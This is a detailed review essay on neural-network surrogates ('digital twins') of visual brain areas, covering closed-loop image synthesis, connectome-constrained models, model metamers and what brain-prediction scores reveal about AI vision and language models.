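Walker, Sinz, Tolias and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, ran a similar experiment on V1 in five mice. On the first day they recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse while the animal viewed 5,000 photographs. Overnight they trained a network on the responses and synthesised a "most exciting input" for each of 150 neurons. Over the following days they showed these images to the same neurons, after matching brightness and contrast so that neither could explain a stronger response to a synthesised image.

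They compared each synthesised image with the neuron's linear receptive field, which is the best image according to a model without the network's nonlinear layers. They also compared it with the best Gabor patch, a set of stripes that fades at the edges and is the textbook stimulus for V1. Finally, they searched 5,000 new photographs for comparison images and showed the ones they found either in full or cropped to the size and position of the synthesised image.

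| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the synthesised image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, in full | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The synthesised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. They so often drove neurons more strongly than Gabor patches did that many V1 neurons in mice evidently prefer something more complex than a striped patch. Their advantage over photographs was smaller. If the two kinds of image were equally effective, about four neurons in 150 would respond significantly less to the synthesised one by chance, so the eleven in the table probably include some real failures. Walker and colleagues had also chosen neurons that responded reliably and that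 their models predicted reasonably well, so the success rate for all V1 neurons could be lower.

Testing how well surrogates can control neurons can also distinguish models with similar prediction scores. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, by Jagadeesh, Fel and colleagues, compared a standard ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist adversarial images. The two predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well but differed greatly in how well they could control the neurons. There may be many more such differences between models with nearly equal leaderboard scores.

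But experimenters can drive a neuron without a surrogate for it. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) used the neuron's own firing rate to search for images that drive it. The researchers showed monkeys a batch of computer-generated images for a tenth of a second each, scored each image by the neuron's response, and used the scores to choose the next batch. This procedure works like selective breeding and needs no theory of why the neuron responds more to some images than to others. A successful surrogate is more impressive because it predicts the effect of an image before the neuron has responded to anything like it.

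### From natural films to gratings, noise and dots

Walker and colleagues had to fit a new network for each experiment, whereas Wang and colleagues could transfer their shared core to new mice. Wang and colleagues also asked whether the core would work for new kinds of stimulus. They adapted the model to four new mice using only natural films, then tested it on still photographs, drifting Gabor patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. No part of any model had trained on these stimuli. The test was demanding because earlier models fitted to natural films had struggled with artificial stimuli.

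For every kind of stimulus, the models with the shared core were more accurate than models trained from scratch on one mouse. With 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching film, they predicted responses to drifting Gabor patches with a median noise-corrected correlation above 0.55. Models trained from scratch needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. A correlation of 0.55 means that the model explains only about 30% of the explainable variance.

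A model that misses much of a neuron's response can still get the neuron's preferences right. Wang and colleagues measured the orientation tuning of about 30,000 neurons in three mice, once in the animals and once in the models. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest tuning in the model, the preferred orientations in animal and model typically differed by 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43% of neurons, the typical difference was 7 degrees. For neurons with strong spatial tuning, the model's estimate of the preferred location was typically within about 2 degrees of visual angle. These figures exclude the many neurons with weak tuning.

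The model never trained on a grating, but the films it trained on are full of moving edges and repeated patterns. Its success suggests that it learned how the neurons respond to these local features and could apply this when the features appeared alone. It's less clear what it would predict for stimuli with no counterpart in its films, such as patterns that change in response to the mouse's own movements.

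The model's weights also carry information about each neuron's visual area and cell type. Wang and colleagues treated a neuron's readout weights as a summary of its visual preferences. A simple classifier used these weights to identify which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy, against 25% by chance. It identified which of 11 cell types the neuron was with 32% accuracy, against 9% by chance, although the model had never received anatomical data. The cell types sit at different depths, and recordings from deeper cells are noisier, so the classifier might only have been detecting depth. However, adding the weights to a classifier that already used depth still improved it significantly.

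These results show that cells with different shapes and locations have different visual preferences. They don't show that any part of the network works like a particular type of cell, since a detailed enough list of each neuron's measured preferences might identify cell types just as well. The weights also help to predict connections between neurons, which is more direct evidence about circuits.

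### Discoveries made in simulation

Once a surrogate has passed such tests, researchers can use it to run experiments that would take far too long in an animal. Two studies from 2026 found new properties of visual neurons this way, but only one tested its synthesised images in the animals.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, wanted to know which changes to an image barely affect a V1 neuron's response. They fitted networks to recordings from 14 mice and found each neuron's most exciting image. They then synthesised 20 variants that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum. They checked the method on simulated cells with known properties, and it gave the expected results. The variants were nearly identical for a simulated simple cell,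 which responds only to stripes in an exact position, but showed the stripes in different positions for a simulated complex cell, which tolerates shifts.

Many of the real neurons had variants of a kind nobody had described before. One part of the receptive field (the region of the image that affects the neuron) contained the same pattern in every variant, while the other part contained different crops of a single texture. Ding and colleagues called this bipartite invariance.

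They then showed the variants to the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the average response was 75% of the response to the most exciting image. The prediction was 85%, so the neurons were somewhat less tolerant than their surrogates. Still, the variants excited the neurons much more than did two sets of control images that were closer, pixel by pixel, to the most exciting image. Randomly altered versions of that image produced 55% of the variants' response, and similar patches of natural images produced 63%.

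The researchers tested the two-part description by building new images that combined the fixed pattern with random crops of the texture. These produced 86% of the response to the original variants, while images made entirely of texture produced only 31%. Removing either part from the most exciting image weakened the response, to 74% without the fixed pattern and 33% without the other part. Electrode recordings gave similar results to calcium imaging, so the two-part structure is unlikely to be an artefact of the microscope.

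Ding and colleagues propose that these neurons help to detect the edges of objects, where one texture gives way to another, but the support for this is weaker. To test it, they searched more than a million crops from photographs of birds, and found that the crops with the highest predicted responses tended to have an object's edge running between the two parts of the receptive field. When they replaced the birds and backgrounds with gratings, 99.1% of the model neurons preferred an image with a boundary. Both results describe the surrogates' responses, and are plausible because the surrogates predict responses to other images well. Showing the same crops to mice would be a direct check.

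The second study, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, covers both monkeys and mice. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) looked for the images that excite a neuron least. Many visual neurons fire steadily even when the screen is grey, so an image could lower their activity. This differs from the usual description of a visual neuron as a detector that fires for its preferred feature and otherwise stays quiet. The researchers fitted surrogates to neurons in macaque V1 and V4, predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs, and examined the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They also synthesised images to raise or lower the predicted response.

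For 281 of 315 V1 neurons with graded responses, the ten least exciting images were significantly more alike than random images. A neuron might, for example, be excited by one kind of contour and suppressed by a particular texture. Karantzas and colleagues call this dual-feature selectivity, and also found it in three mouse visual areas.

They acknowledge that their conclusions "rely heavily on in silico analyses", meaning simulations, rather than on direct experiments. For each neuron, they did take the test image with the lowest predicted response and look up the response recorded in the monkey. Among neurons with graded responses, it was usually below baseline, so the suppression is real. But the test set had only 75 photographs (which the V4 experiment showed in both colour and grey), so these recordings can't establish that the extreme images from the search of 1.2 million, or the synthesised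 ones, would suppress the neurons as predicted.

The other main check was to run the extreme images through a second model. For V1, the second model had the same architecture with new starting weights, and for V4 it had a different architecture. The same images were extreme in the second model. This rules out quirks of a single training run, but both models were trained on the same recordings and could share an error that those recordings don't correct. Karantzas and colleagues also cite another group that found preferred and "anti-preferred" stimuli in separate V4 recordings, which makes their main claim more credible than the simulations alone would.

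Their claim that responses vary smoothly between the two extremes needs more caution. They described each image by two numbers, its similarity to the neuron's most exciting image and to its least exciting one. In V4 neurons with graded responses, these numbers explained on average 23% of the variance in the activity predicted by the surrogate, against 4% when random images replaced the two extremes. So the two features matter, but most of the variance in the surrogate's predictions depends on something else.

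Other simulated findings have not yet been tested in animals. Qiu, Schmors and colleagues (2026), in *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*, modelled the nerve endings that carry signals from the eye to a midbrain area involved in escaping predators. They trained the model on natural films, and it also predicted responses to flickering light and moving bars. They then simulated an approaching object and identified a small group of cell types that appear to signal an imminent collision. They rightly present this as a testable prediction, and it narrows the search for the relevant cells.

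### Repeating classic experiments on a simulated human brain

With human fMRI, researchers can test a surrogate against decades of published experiments. Meta's TRIBE v2 passes video, sound and text through three pretrained AI models and predicts the response across the whole brain. D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on four datasets with 695 other people (*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, 2026).

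TRIBE v2 predicted the average response of a group of new people, without any data from them, better than most members' own scans did. In the dataset with the clearest signal, its correlation with the group average was close to 0.4, about twice the median volunteer's. A single person's scan is a weak benchmark because it contains a great deal of noise. If the signal shared by the group makes up 4% of the variance in a scan, the scan's correlation with that signal will be 0.2 (√0.04). A correlation of 0.4 means that TRIBE v2 explained about 16% of the variance in the group average, before any correction for noise. When fine-tuned on some of a new person's data, it did two to four times as well as a linear model fitted to that person alone.

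d'Ascoli and colleagues then simulated standard experiments from a separate dataset. They presented the model with pictures for one second each, at eight-second intervals, and compared the predicted responses to different categories. The resulting maps showed the known areas for faces, places, bodies and written words. In language experiments, the model predicted stronger responses to speech than to other sounds in the language network, and more activity on the left side of the brain for sentences than for lists of words. It also reproduced differences between simple and complex sentences, and between descriptions of emotional and physical pain.

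The new pictures and sentences came in a format unlike films and podcasts, so this does test transfer. But such a map only shows where the average response to faces is larger than the average response to other things. A model can predict this correctly while missing most of the variation from moment to moment. Films also contain plenty of faces, and the pretrained video model probably distinguishes them from buildings already, so TRIBE v2 mainly had to learn which parts of the brain respond to each. Predicting these maps is useful for planning experiments, but it explains little about how the face area recognises a face.

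The results of the simulated experiments were also known in advance. A stronger test would be to simulate an experiment nobody has run, publish the prediction, and then scan people. D'Ascoli and colleagues list other limits, including that fMRI is slow and that the model treats the brain as a passive observer.

### Looking for a surrogate's mistakes

Besides searching for images that should excite a neuron, researchers can search for images that a surrogate treats as equivalent and test whether people do too.

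Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this for networks of vision and hearing. They took a natural picture or sound *x*₀, chose a stage *k* of the network, and adjusted a noise stimulus *x* to minimise

$$\lVert f_k(x) - f_k(x_0) \rVert^2 ,$$

where *fₖ* is the activity at that stage. The result is a model metamer, which produces nearly the same activity as the original from that stage onwards. The network therefore gives it the same label.

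Suppose a stage of the network matched a stage of the human brain, and all the information needed for recognition passed through it. People would then recognise a metamer as easily as its original, because all later processing would be the same for both. But metamers from the late stages of standard networks were often completely unrecognisable, whether or not the networks were trained with labels. Changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier to recognise, but they remained harder to recognise than the originals.

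Networks also often failed to recognise one another's metamers, and the ones they could recognise tended to be those that people could recognise too. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that the task doesn't require it to ignore. This counts against the idea that hard tasks push all networks towards one solution, at least for the networks in the study. A network's score on standard brain benchmarks also poorly predicted how recognisable its metamers were. Natural photographs rarely differ only in the ways that a network wrongly ignores, so a regression on photographs is unlikely to detect the problem.

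Ding and colleagues' variants are a looser, single-neuron version of this test, since their surrogates predicted nearly the same response to all 20 images. The mouse neurons mostly did respond similarly to them. The surrogates had been trained on those neurons' responses and had to match only one neuron at a time, whereas Feather and colleagues' networks had been trained on other data and the metamers had to match a whole network stage.

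Metamers test one model at a time. To compare rivals, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, synthesised images on which two models disagree. Suppose the goal is an image that model A sees as a 3 and model B sees as a 7. The search maximises

$$\min\{\,p_A(3),\; 1-p_A(7),\; p_B(7),\; 1-p_B(3)\,\},$$

where *p* is the probability that each model assigns to the presence of a digit. If A gives 0.95 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 7, and B gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.2 for a 3, the four numbers are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the score is 0.8. A high score requires both models to be confident and to contradict each other, so at least one of them must differ from human judgement.

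Golan and colleagues did this for handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, and asked people what they saw. Models that had learned what the images in each category look like predicted people's answers better than models that had learned only to assign labels. This difference is more informative than a near-tie on ordinary images, where most of the models would usually have been right. Even the best model did not fully explain people's answers.

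### Same responses, different circuits

When a surrogate correctly predicts how an animal's neurons respond to images unlike those it was trained on, it provides a good account of their input–output function over the range of stimuli tested. This is a stronger conclusion than a score on held-out photographs allows. The neurons' responses also rule out any mechanism that would have produced different ones, including many that fit the original recordings.

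But different circuits can produce the same responses, as the relay and the loop do. The suppression that Karantzas and colleagues found could come from inhibitory cells that connect directly to the recorded neuron, or from inhibition of an earlier cell that excites it. Surrogates of the two circuits would produce the same images and control the neuron equally well. Blocking the inhibitory connections onto the recorded neuron would remove the suppression in the first circuit but not in the second. Karantzas and colleagues leave open which circuit causes the suppression, and suggest using wiring diagrams to find out.

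*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes closed-loop experiments as a step towards causal evidence. They are, but the experimenter changes the image, so the evidence is about how images affect neurons. The review also suggests using synthesised images to control one brain area while measuring the effect on another. This could help, but the image also affects the second area by other routes, so a change there may not have come through the first.

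## Checks against anatomy, wiring and the model's own units

A wiring diagram would show whether the circuit is the relay or the loop, but not how strong the loop is, because it doesn't give connection strengths. Anatomy can therefore rule out some mechanisms that recorded responses can't, but not all of them. Researchers have used it to check a fitted surrogate's units against real cells, and to build measured connections into a network before training.

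### Interneurons in the retina

The best evidence that a surrogate's parts can match a circuit's parts comes from the retina. Photoreceptors detect light and pass signals to bipolar cells, which drive ganglion cells. The fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells modify the signals on the way, mostly by inhibition. Bipolar and amacrine cells are interneurons, meaning they lie between the circuit's input and output. Many retinal cells are either ON cells, which respond to brightening, or OFF cells, which respond to dimming.

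Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, fitted convolutional networks to the firing of salamander ganglion cells during 50 minutes of natural images. The predictions came close to the limit set by the cells' variability. The researchers then compared the networks' internal units with voltage recordings from 43 interneurons in other retinas, which were not used to fit the networks. For this comparison, they showed the networks the same flickering checkerboard used in the interneuron recordings.

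For each interneuron, they looked for the most similar single unit among a network's 16 types. They allowed no weighted sums, so a network that had the right information but spread it across the wrong units would have failed. The best matches were about as close as the best matches between one recorded interneuron and another. That benchmark may be a little low, because most of the 43 interneurons were OFF cells recorded for other studies, and in such a small set a cell's closest match may belong to a different type. Networks trained from different random weights developed very similar units, and the units that best matched interneurons tended to reappear in networks fitted to other retinas.

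The design of the networks made this check possible. Signals pass through three strong thresholds between the photoreceptors and the optic nerve: transmitter release by bipolar cells, transmitter release by amacrine cells, and spiking by ganglion cells. The researchers therefore used three layers, each a set of filters followed by a threshold. The voltage in a bipolar cell's body corresponds to a first-layer signal before its threshold, so they could compare the two. The networks repeat each filter across the image, much as the retina repeats each cell type across its surface. The researchers also used only eight unit types in each of the first two layers, the fewest that gave nearly the best predictions, which left little room for spare units.

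Yamins and Nayebi's theorems suggest that this would help because thresholds in the right places leave a small network less freedom to scramble its signals. Another advantage of the retina over an area such as IT is that the picture on the screen is nearly its whole input.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't claim that each layer corresponds to a class of cell. Some amacrine cells matched first-layer units, although they would fit more naturally in the second layer. A unit in the network can excite some targets and inhibit others, but real interneurons mostly can't. All signals in the network pass through the second layer, whereas real bipolar cells also contact ganglion cells directly. The retina has more than 50 types of interneuron, and the researchers expect that a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units would need more than eight types per layer.

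### From units to circuit hypotheses

Once units resemble cells, researchers can ask which of them produce a known response. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, developed a method for doing this with an earlier version of the retinal network. It splits a ganglion cell's predicted firing rate *r* into one contribution per unit:

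$$r = \sum_c z_c\,G_c, \qquad G_c = \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_c}\right|_{\alpha s} d\alpha ,$$

where *z_c* is the output of unit *c*'s filter for the stimulus *s*. *G_c* is the average sensitivity of the firing rate to that unit as the stimulus fades in from a grey screen, with α rising from 0 to 1. Suppose the firing rate is 2*a* − *b* whenever that is positive, and a stimulus gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 4. The rate is then 2, made up of a contribution of 6 from the first unit and −4 from the second.

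The first layer has 10,368 units, counting every position. For simple stimuli such as full-screen flashes, Tanaka and colleagues could add up each unit type's contributions across positions, keep the two or three largest, and build a small circuit from those. For three phenomena, the small circuit agreed with explanations that physiologists had already proposed. One was motion anticipation, in which a moving bar causes a wave of activity that runs slightly ahead of where retinal delays should put it. In the small circuit, inhibition trims the trailing edge of the wave, which moves its peak forward.

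The fourth phenomenon, the omitted stimulus response, had no satisfactory explanation. When a flash is omitted after a regular series, a ganglion cell fires a burst whose timing depends on the rhythm of the flashes. Tanaka and colleagues traced the burst to one OFF pathway and two ON pathways. The 2023 study, by largely the same group, traced it to two OFF pathways and one ON pathway whose response swings one way and then the other. In both versions, the timing shifts because one unit type contributes more when the flashes come faster.

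Part of the disagreement may be about labels, because the 2019 paper classified these units by their effect on the ganglion cell, while the later paper generally classified them by their own response to light. Even so, networks that predict the retina's activity very well yielded two different sets of components for the same response. Drug experiments suggest that the response requires ON bipolar cells, which is compatible with both sets. Silencing particular types of bipolar cell would be a stronger test.

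The parts a network develops also depend on the stimuli used to fit it. Networks fitted to white noise instead of natural images lacked the ON unit and did not produce the omitted stimulus response.

### Building a network on a fly's wiring

Electron microscopy can show every synapse in a block of tissue, producing a map of connections called a connectome. The map gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly each neuron responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a network on a task could supply the missing values.

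They modelled 64 cell types in the motion pathways of the fruit fly, with 45,669 model neurons that each stand for a particular neuron in the animal. In simplified notation, the voltage *V* of neuron *i* follows

$$\tau_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,\max(0,V_j) + e_i ,$$

where *Nᵢⱼ* is the number of synapses from neuron *j*, σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, α is the strength of one synapse, and *e* is the light input to photoreceptors. The connectome supplied *N*, and data on transmitters and receptors supplied σ. Training had to find α, the time constant τ and the resting voltage. Neurons of the same type share these values, so a network with 1.5 million connections had only 734 free parameters.

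Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models to estimate motion in short films, without using any neural recordings. A small decoding network read each model's activity at a single moment, so the model itself had to compare past and present, as motion detection requires. They then compared the trained models with the results of 26 published studies.

Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types prefer light or dark, and the median prediction across the models was right for all of them. The model that did the task best was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the direction of moving bright edges, that T5 cells do the same for dark edges, and that the cells providing their input do not detect direction. In the best models, T4 cells detected direction through fast excitation and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring position, as experimenters had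 found in flies. The models made some errors, such as predicting the wrong response to brief flashes in a cell type called Tm4.

The researchers also removed constraints one at a time to see which mattered. Models with the right wiring but random values for the free parameters still predicted light and dark preferences well but predicted direction selectivity poorly, so the light and dark predictions depend more on the wiring than on the task. Models that did the task but had only a list of which cell types connect to each other also predicted activity poorly. The wiring had to be known cell by cell, and the number of synapses mattered for predicting the preferred direction correctly.

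### What the wiring leaves open

Even with the full connectome and a task, the 50 models did not all learn the same mechanism. In flies, T4c cells prefer upward motion. They did so in one group of models, but they preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preferred direction in a third. The average task error was 5.297 in the correct group and 5.316 in the reversed one, a difference of less than 0.4%. In the reversed models, two cell types that inhibit T4 had swapped their preferences for light and dark. An experimenter who knew only that T4c prefers upward motion could discard the wrong models, and the remaining ones would correctly predict the light and dark preferences of both inhibitory types.

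In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2024) give a general theory of such cases. They train a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that stands for the real circuit. The two have the same connections, but the student's neurons and synapses start with properties that differ from the teacher's. The connectome is often not enough to determine the teacher's activity, even when the student also does the teacher's task. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

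*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a related abstract, reports that the number of neurons to record depends on the number of dimensions in the activity. As a simplified example, suppose that two shared signals, *p* and *q*, drive a whole circuit, and that the wiring shows how much of each reaches every neuron. One neuron receives *p* + *q*, another *p* − *q*, and a third 3*p* + *q*. If the inputs to the first two are 5 and 1, then *p* = 3 and *q* = 2, so the third neuron's input must be 11. The same two recordings would be enough for a circuit of 3,000 neurons. Calculating the third input requires knowing the wiring. Real circuits are harder because each neuron's sensitivity is also unknown. The theory can also be used to identify which neurons would be most informative to record.

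These results come from simulated circuits in which the student's equations have the right form. If real neurons interact in ways that the equations omit, such as through electrical synapses or hormones (the fly model omits both), a student could match the recorded neurons and still be wrong about the rest.

How well a circuit's activity can be recovered from its wiring also depends on how dense the wiring is. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, as stand-ins for real circuits, and tried to recover their activity from the task and a map of which units were connected. The median correlation between true and recovered responses was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. Sparse wiring, which most brains have, helps this approach because each absent connection leaves one fewer strength to guess.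 When noisy estimates of the connection strengths were also provided, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

### A wiring rule in mouse cortex

Researchers have recorded activity and mapped synapses in the same cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, though no complete connectome of a mouse brain exists yet. The MICrONS project recorded about 76,000 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the tissue with electron microscopes. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2024) used these data and a digital twin of the mouse to test whether neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect.

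The researchers used the anatomy to identify connections, checking the automated tracing by hand, which gave them 148 neurons with known responses and 4,811 of their targets. The anatomy also provided an unusually good control group of neurons that came within 5 micrometres of a traced fibre but formed no synapse with it. These neurons could have connected, so location alone can't explain a difference between them and the real targets.

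The researchers used the twin, built on Wang and colleagues' model, to measure how similar two neurons' responses were. The mouse had seen only six film clips often enough for a direct comparison, but the twin could predict responses to 250 new clips. In other mice, the researchers checked both methods against a longer set of recordings, and the twin's estimates were more accurate than those from six clips. The researchers could also use each neuron's feature weights and position in the twin to separate what the neuron responds to from the part of the visual field it responds to.

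Connected neurons had more similar responses than neurons whose fibres passed close to each other without forming a synapse. This held within V1, within higher visual areas, and for connections in both directions between them. A neuron's fibre tended to run close to neurons that responded to similar features and to nearby parts of the screen. But among the neurons a fibre passed, only similarity of features made a synapse more likely.

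Ding and colleagues found the same basic rule when they used the mouse's recorded responses instead of the twin's predictions, so that result holds even if the twin is wrong. Separating features from position still relies on the twin, although they also checked its positions against standard measurements. The rule describes an average tendency, and some of the effects are very small. For example, the correlation between the similarity of two neurons and the size of the synapse between them was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variance in synapse size.

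The rule describes the brain's wiring but doesn't show what that wiring does. Neurons may respond alike because they are connected, or connect because they respond alike. To explore a possible function, the researchers trained a recurrent network to classify images. The network developed a similar rule, and removing connections between similar units hurt its performance more than removing random connections of equal strength. Testing this in a mouse would require silencing selected connections.

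This study used the twin as a measuring instrument. The researchers say they treat it as a black box, and their conclusion would hold even if nothing inside it resembled the mouse's cortex.

### The inside of a digital twin

In the fly model, each unit stands for a known neuron, so an experimenter can check the units one at a time. The retinal networks have few enough units that an experimenter can do nearly the same with them. A typical twin of visual cortex is built around a general-purpose network, with no known match between its units and individual cells. Researchers can still compare twins that predict equally well to see whether they work similarly inside.

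Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained twins of mouse V1 with eight different designs for the part that processes each image. Everything else was the same, including the later recurrent stage and the recordings from three freely moving mice. The team then froze each trained twin and tested how well a linear classifier could use its internal activity to identify the orientation of stripes, the presence of a faint target, or the direction of moving dots.

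Better predictors generally made this information easier to read. Across the eight designs, prediction accuracy correlated at 0.88 with performance on faint targets and at 0.79 with performance on orientation. For motion the correlation was 0.69, which was not quite significant with so few designs. Better predictors also spread their activity over more dimensions, which brought them closer to mouse V1, though activity in all of them was still concentrated in fewer dimensions than in V1.

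But two of the twins predicted neurons almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, and were almost equally good at detecting faint targets. On orientation, where guessing would give 12.5%, the classifier was right 78% of the time with the first twin and 61% with the second, which was the slightly better predictor. The 61% score varied a good deal among three training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The orientation test also used the output of the image-processing part. The recurrent stage might reduce the difference before the twin makes its predictions, but even then the twins would reach similar predictions by different steps.

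The tests show what a classifier can extract from a twin, which may differ from what the twin uses. They also can't show which twin is more like the mouse, because the researchers did not run the same orientation test on the recorded neurons. Lima and colleagues state that digital twins are not mechanistic models of cortical circuits.

In *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) tested Wang and colleagues' mouse model directly against biology. They presented moving gratings, lines and dots to the model and recorded 2,000 units at each of several stages. They then compared the patterns of activity with recordings from mouse retina and V1.

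None of the model's stages closely resembled the retina or V1. The early, mostly feedforward stage contained a group of units, absent in the retina, that responded strongly to every stimulus. The researchers traced these units to an artefact at the edges of the images. The recurrent stage separated the stimuli best, but its activity over time followed simpler and more tangled paths than activity in V1. In the readout stage, units fell into tight clusters with near-identical responses, whereas real cells vary more even within a type. The model's final output was much more lifelike because it combines many of these specialised features for each neuron.

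Some of these mismatches were to be expected. Wang and colleagues fitted the model to visual cortex and had no data from the retina, so training did not push its early stage to imitate the retina. Units of the same kind in a convolutional network also respond alike by design. The model's counterpart to a neuron is its final output, while the readout features are used to compute that output. Bertram and colleagues also studied only one model with a limited set of stimuli. Their results are still a good reason not to treat a stage of this model as a stage of the mouse's visual system without separate evidence.

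The retina and fly models may have done better for reasons besides anatomy. They describe circuits close to the eye, with known inputs and decades of earlier experiments to check against. A cortical model tied to anatomy might do less well. The simulated zebrafish is a cleaner comparison, because the same search recovered far more of the true wiring when the researchers gave it information about the circuit's structure. Ding and colleagues suggest constraining the architecture of future twins so that their internal parameters are easier to interpret. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would be a good place to try this, since researchers could build a twin using some of the mapped connections and test whether it predicts the others.

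## What a good fit to the brain shows about an AI system

A network that predicts a brain area's activity doesn't necessarily compute as that area does, although people also use surrogates to conclude that it does. The clearest counterexample is text-only language models, which predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to stories but have never processed a sound.

### Letters and sounds

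Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, looked for the reason in fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same radio stories. They compared three models trained on text (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) with two trained on speech (Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper). For each model, they measured how much of its fit depended on simple features of the stimulus, such as the number of letters in the words heard during each two-second scan. If *L* is a table of these features and *W* a table of the model's activations, ridge regression finds the weights θ that best predict *W* from *L*. They then subtracted the prediction,

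$$W_{\text{residual}} = W - L\theta ,$$

and used what remained to predict the brain.

Removing the textual features eliminated almost all of the text models' fit to early auditory cortex. Mariya Toneva, one of the researchers, writes in The Transmitter that the fit "immediately vanished" when the team disturbed the model's information about word length. She explains that words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so a model that encodes word length can predict responses in an area that tracks sounds. Oota and colleagues attribute the fit to simple textual features more generally, including the number of words and how much their length varies.

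The models carry information about what the auditory cortex responds to, in the sense that letter counts help to predict sound counts. But this doesn't show that they represent sounds, and they can't be running the auditory cortex's algorithm, which starts from a sound wave. A list of words like "though" (six letters, two sounds) and "taxi" (four letters, five sounds) would separate the two counts, but ordinary stories contain too few such words to do so.

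In brain regions that process language at a later stage, the text models kept most of their fit, and removing letter count reduced BERT's fit by at most 20%. The speech models, by contrast, kept much of their fit in early auditory cortex but lost all of it in the later language regions. A good score can therefore have different causes in different parts of the same brain.

Oota and colleagues conclude that the speech models lack the kind of meaning that later language regions represent, which may be slightly too harsh. The features they removed included pairs of adjacent speech sounds, which carry much of the information needed to identify short words, so the procedure may have removed some information about meaning too. Removing the sound pairs also reduced BERT's fit in later language regions by 20 to 40%. The speech models are also small and old, and Shimizu and colleagues found that the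 part of the fit that simple features can't explain grows with a speech network's size.

### What vision models have in common

Convergence is a better argument for the inference. If many different networks learn the same features, and the brain has those features too, the match is unlikely to be an accident of one network's training. Chen and Bonner found such features among more than 200,000 dimensions of network activity. Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. Human fMRI responses best predicted the few dimensions that nearly every trained network shared.

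Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined what the shared dimensions contain. They showed 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories and calculated how similar each model's responses were to every pair of photographs. They then approximated each model's table of similarities *S* as

$$S \approx WW^\top ,$$

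where *W* has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it. One column might have high values for animals, another for red things. To find out how universal a dimension was, the researchers paired the columns of each model one to one with those of every other model and averaged the agreement within the pairs, corrected for chance. A score of 1 would mean that every model had an identical dimension.

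The highest score was 0.54, compared with about 0.84 for repeated analyses of a single model. When people looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension, they could make no sense of 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food.

Models with more universal dimensions predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 models. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted IT better than the other half. The universal half was also better at predicting which of three objects people would judge the odd one out, with 42% accuracy compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for chance. The correlation across models, unlike the comparison within models, may be partly due to 25 networks trained on narrow tasks such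 as removing noise from images. All 25 had low universality, and if they also predicted IT poorly, they would strengthen the correlation.

Universality barely correlated with a model's size or its accuracy on ImageNet, and did not differ significantly between convolutional networks and transformers. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains it. But some of their comparisons are too small to show much, such as the one between training on images alone and training with captions, which used only nine models. And the training task made a large difference in 23 of the narrowly trained networks, which shared an architecture and a set of photographs. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions.

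These results are good evidence that networks and brains group objects in similar ways. They are much weaker evidence about algorithms, because a dimension is defined by which photographs belong to it. One network could recognise animals by fur texture and another by outline, and both would have the same "animal" dimension as long as the photographs showed ordinary animals. The two networks would respond differently to an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The contravariance theorems might rule out such differences for hard enough tasks, but only under conditions that nobody has verified for these models and the brain. Model metamers suggest that networks do differ in this way, since metamers generated from one network are often unrecognisable to another.

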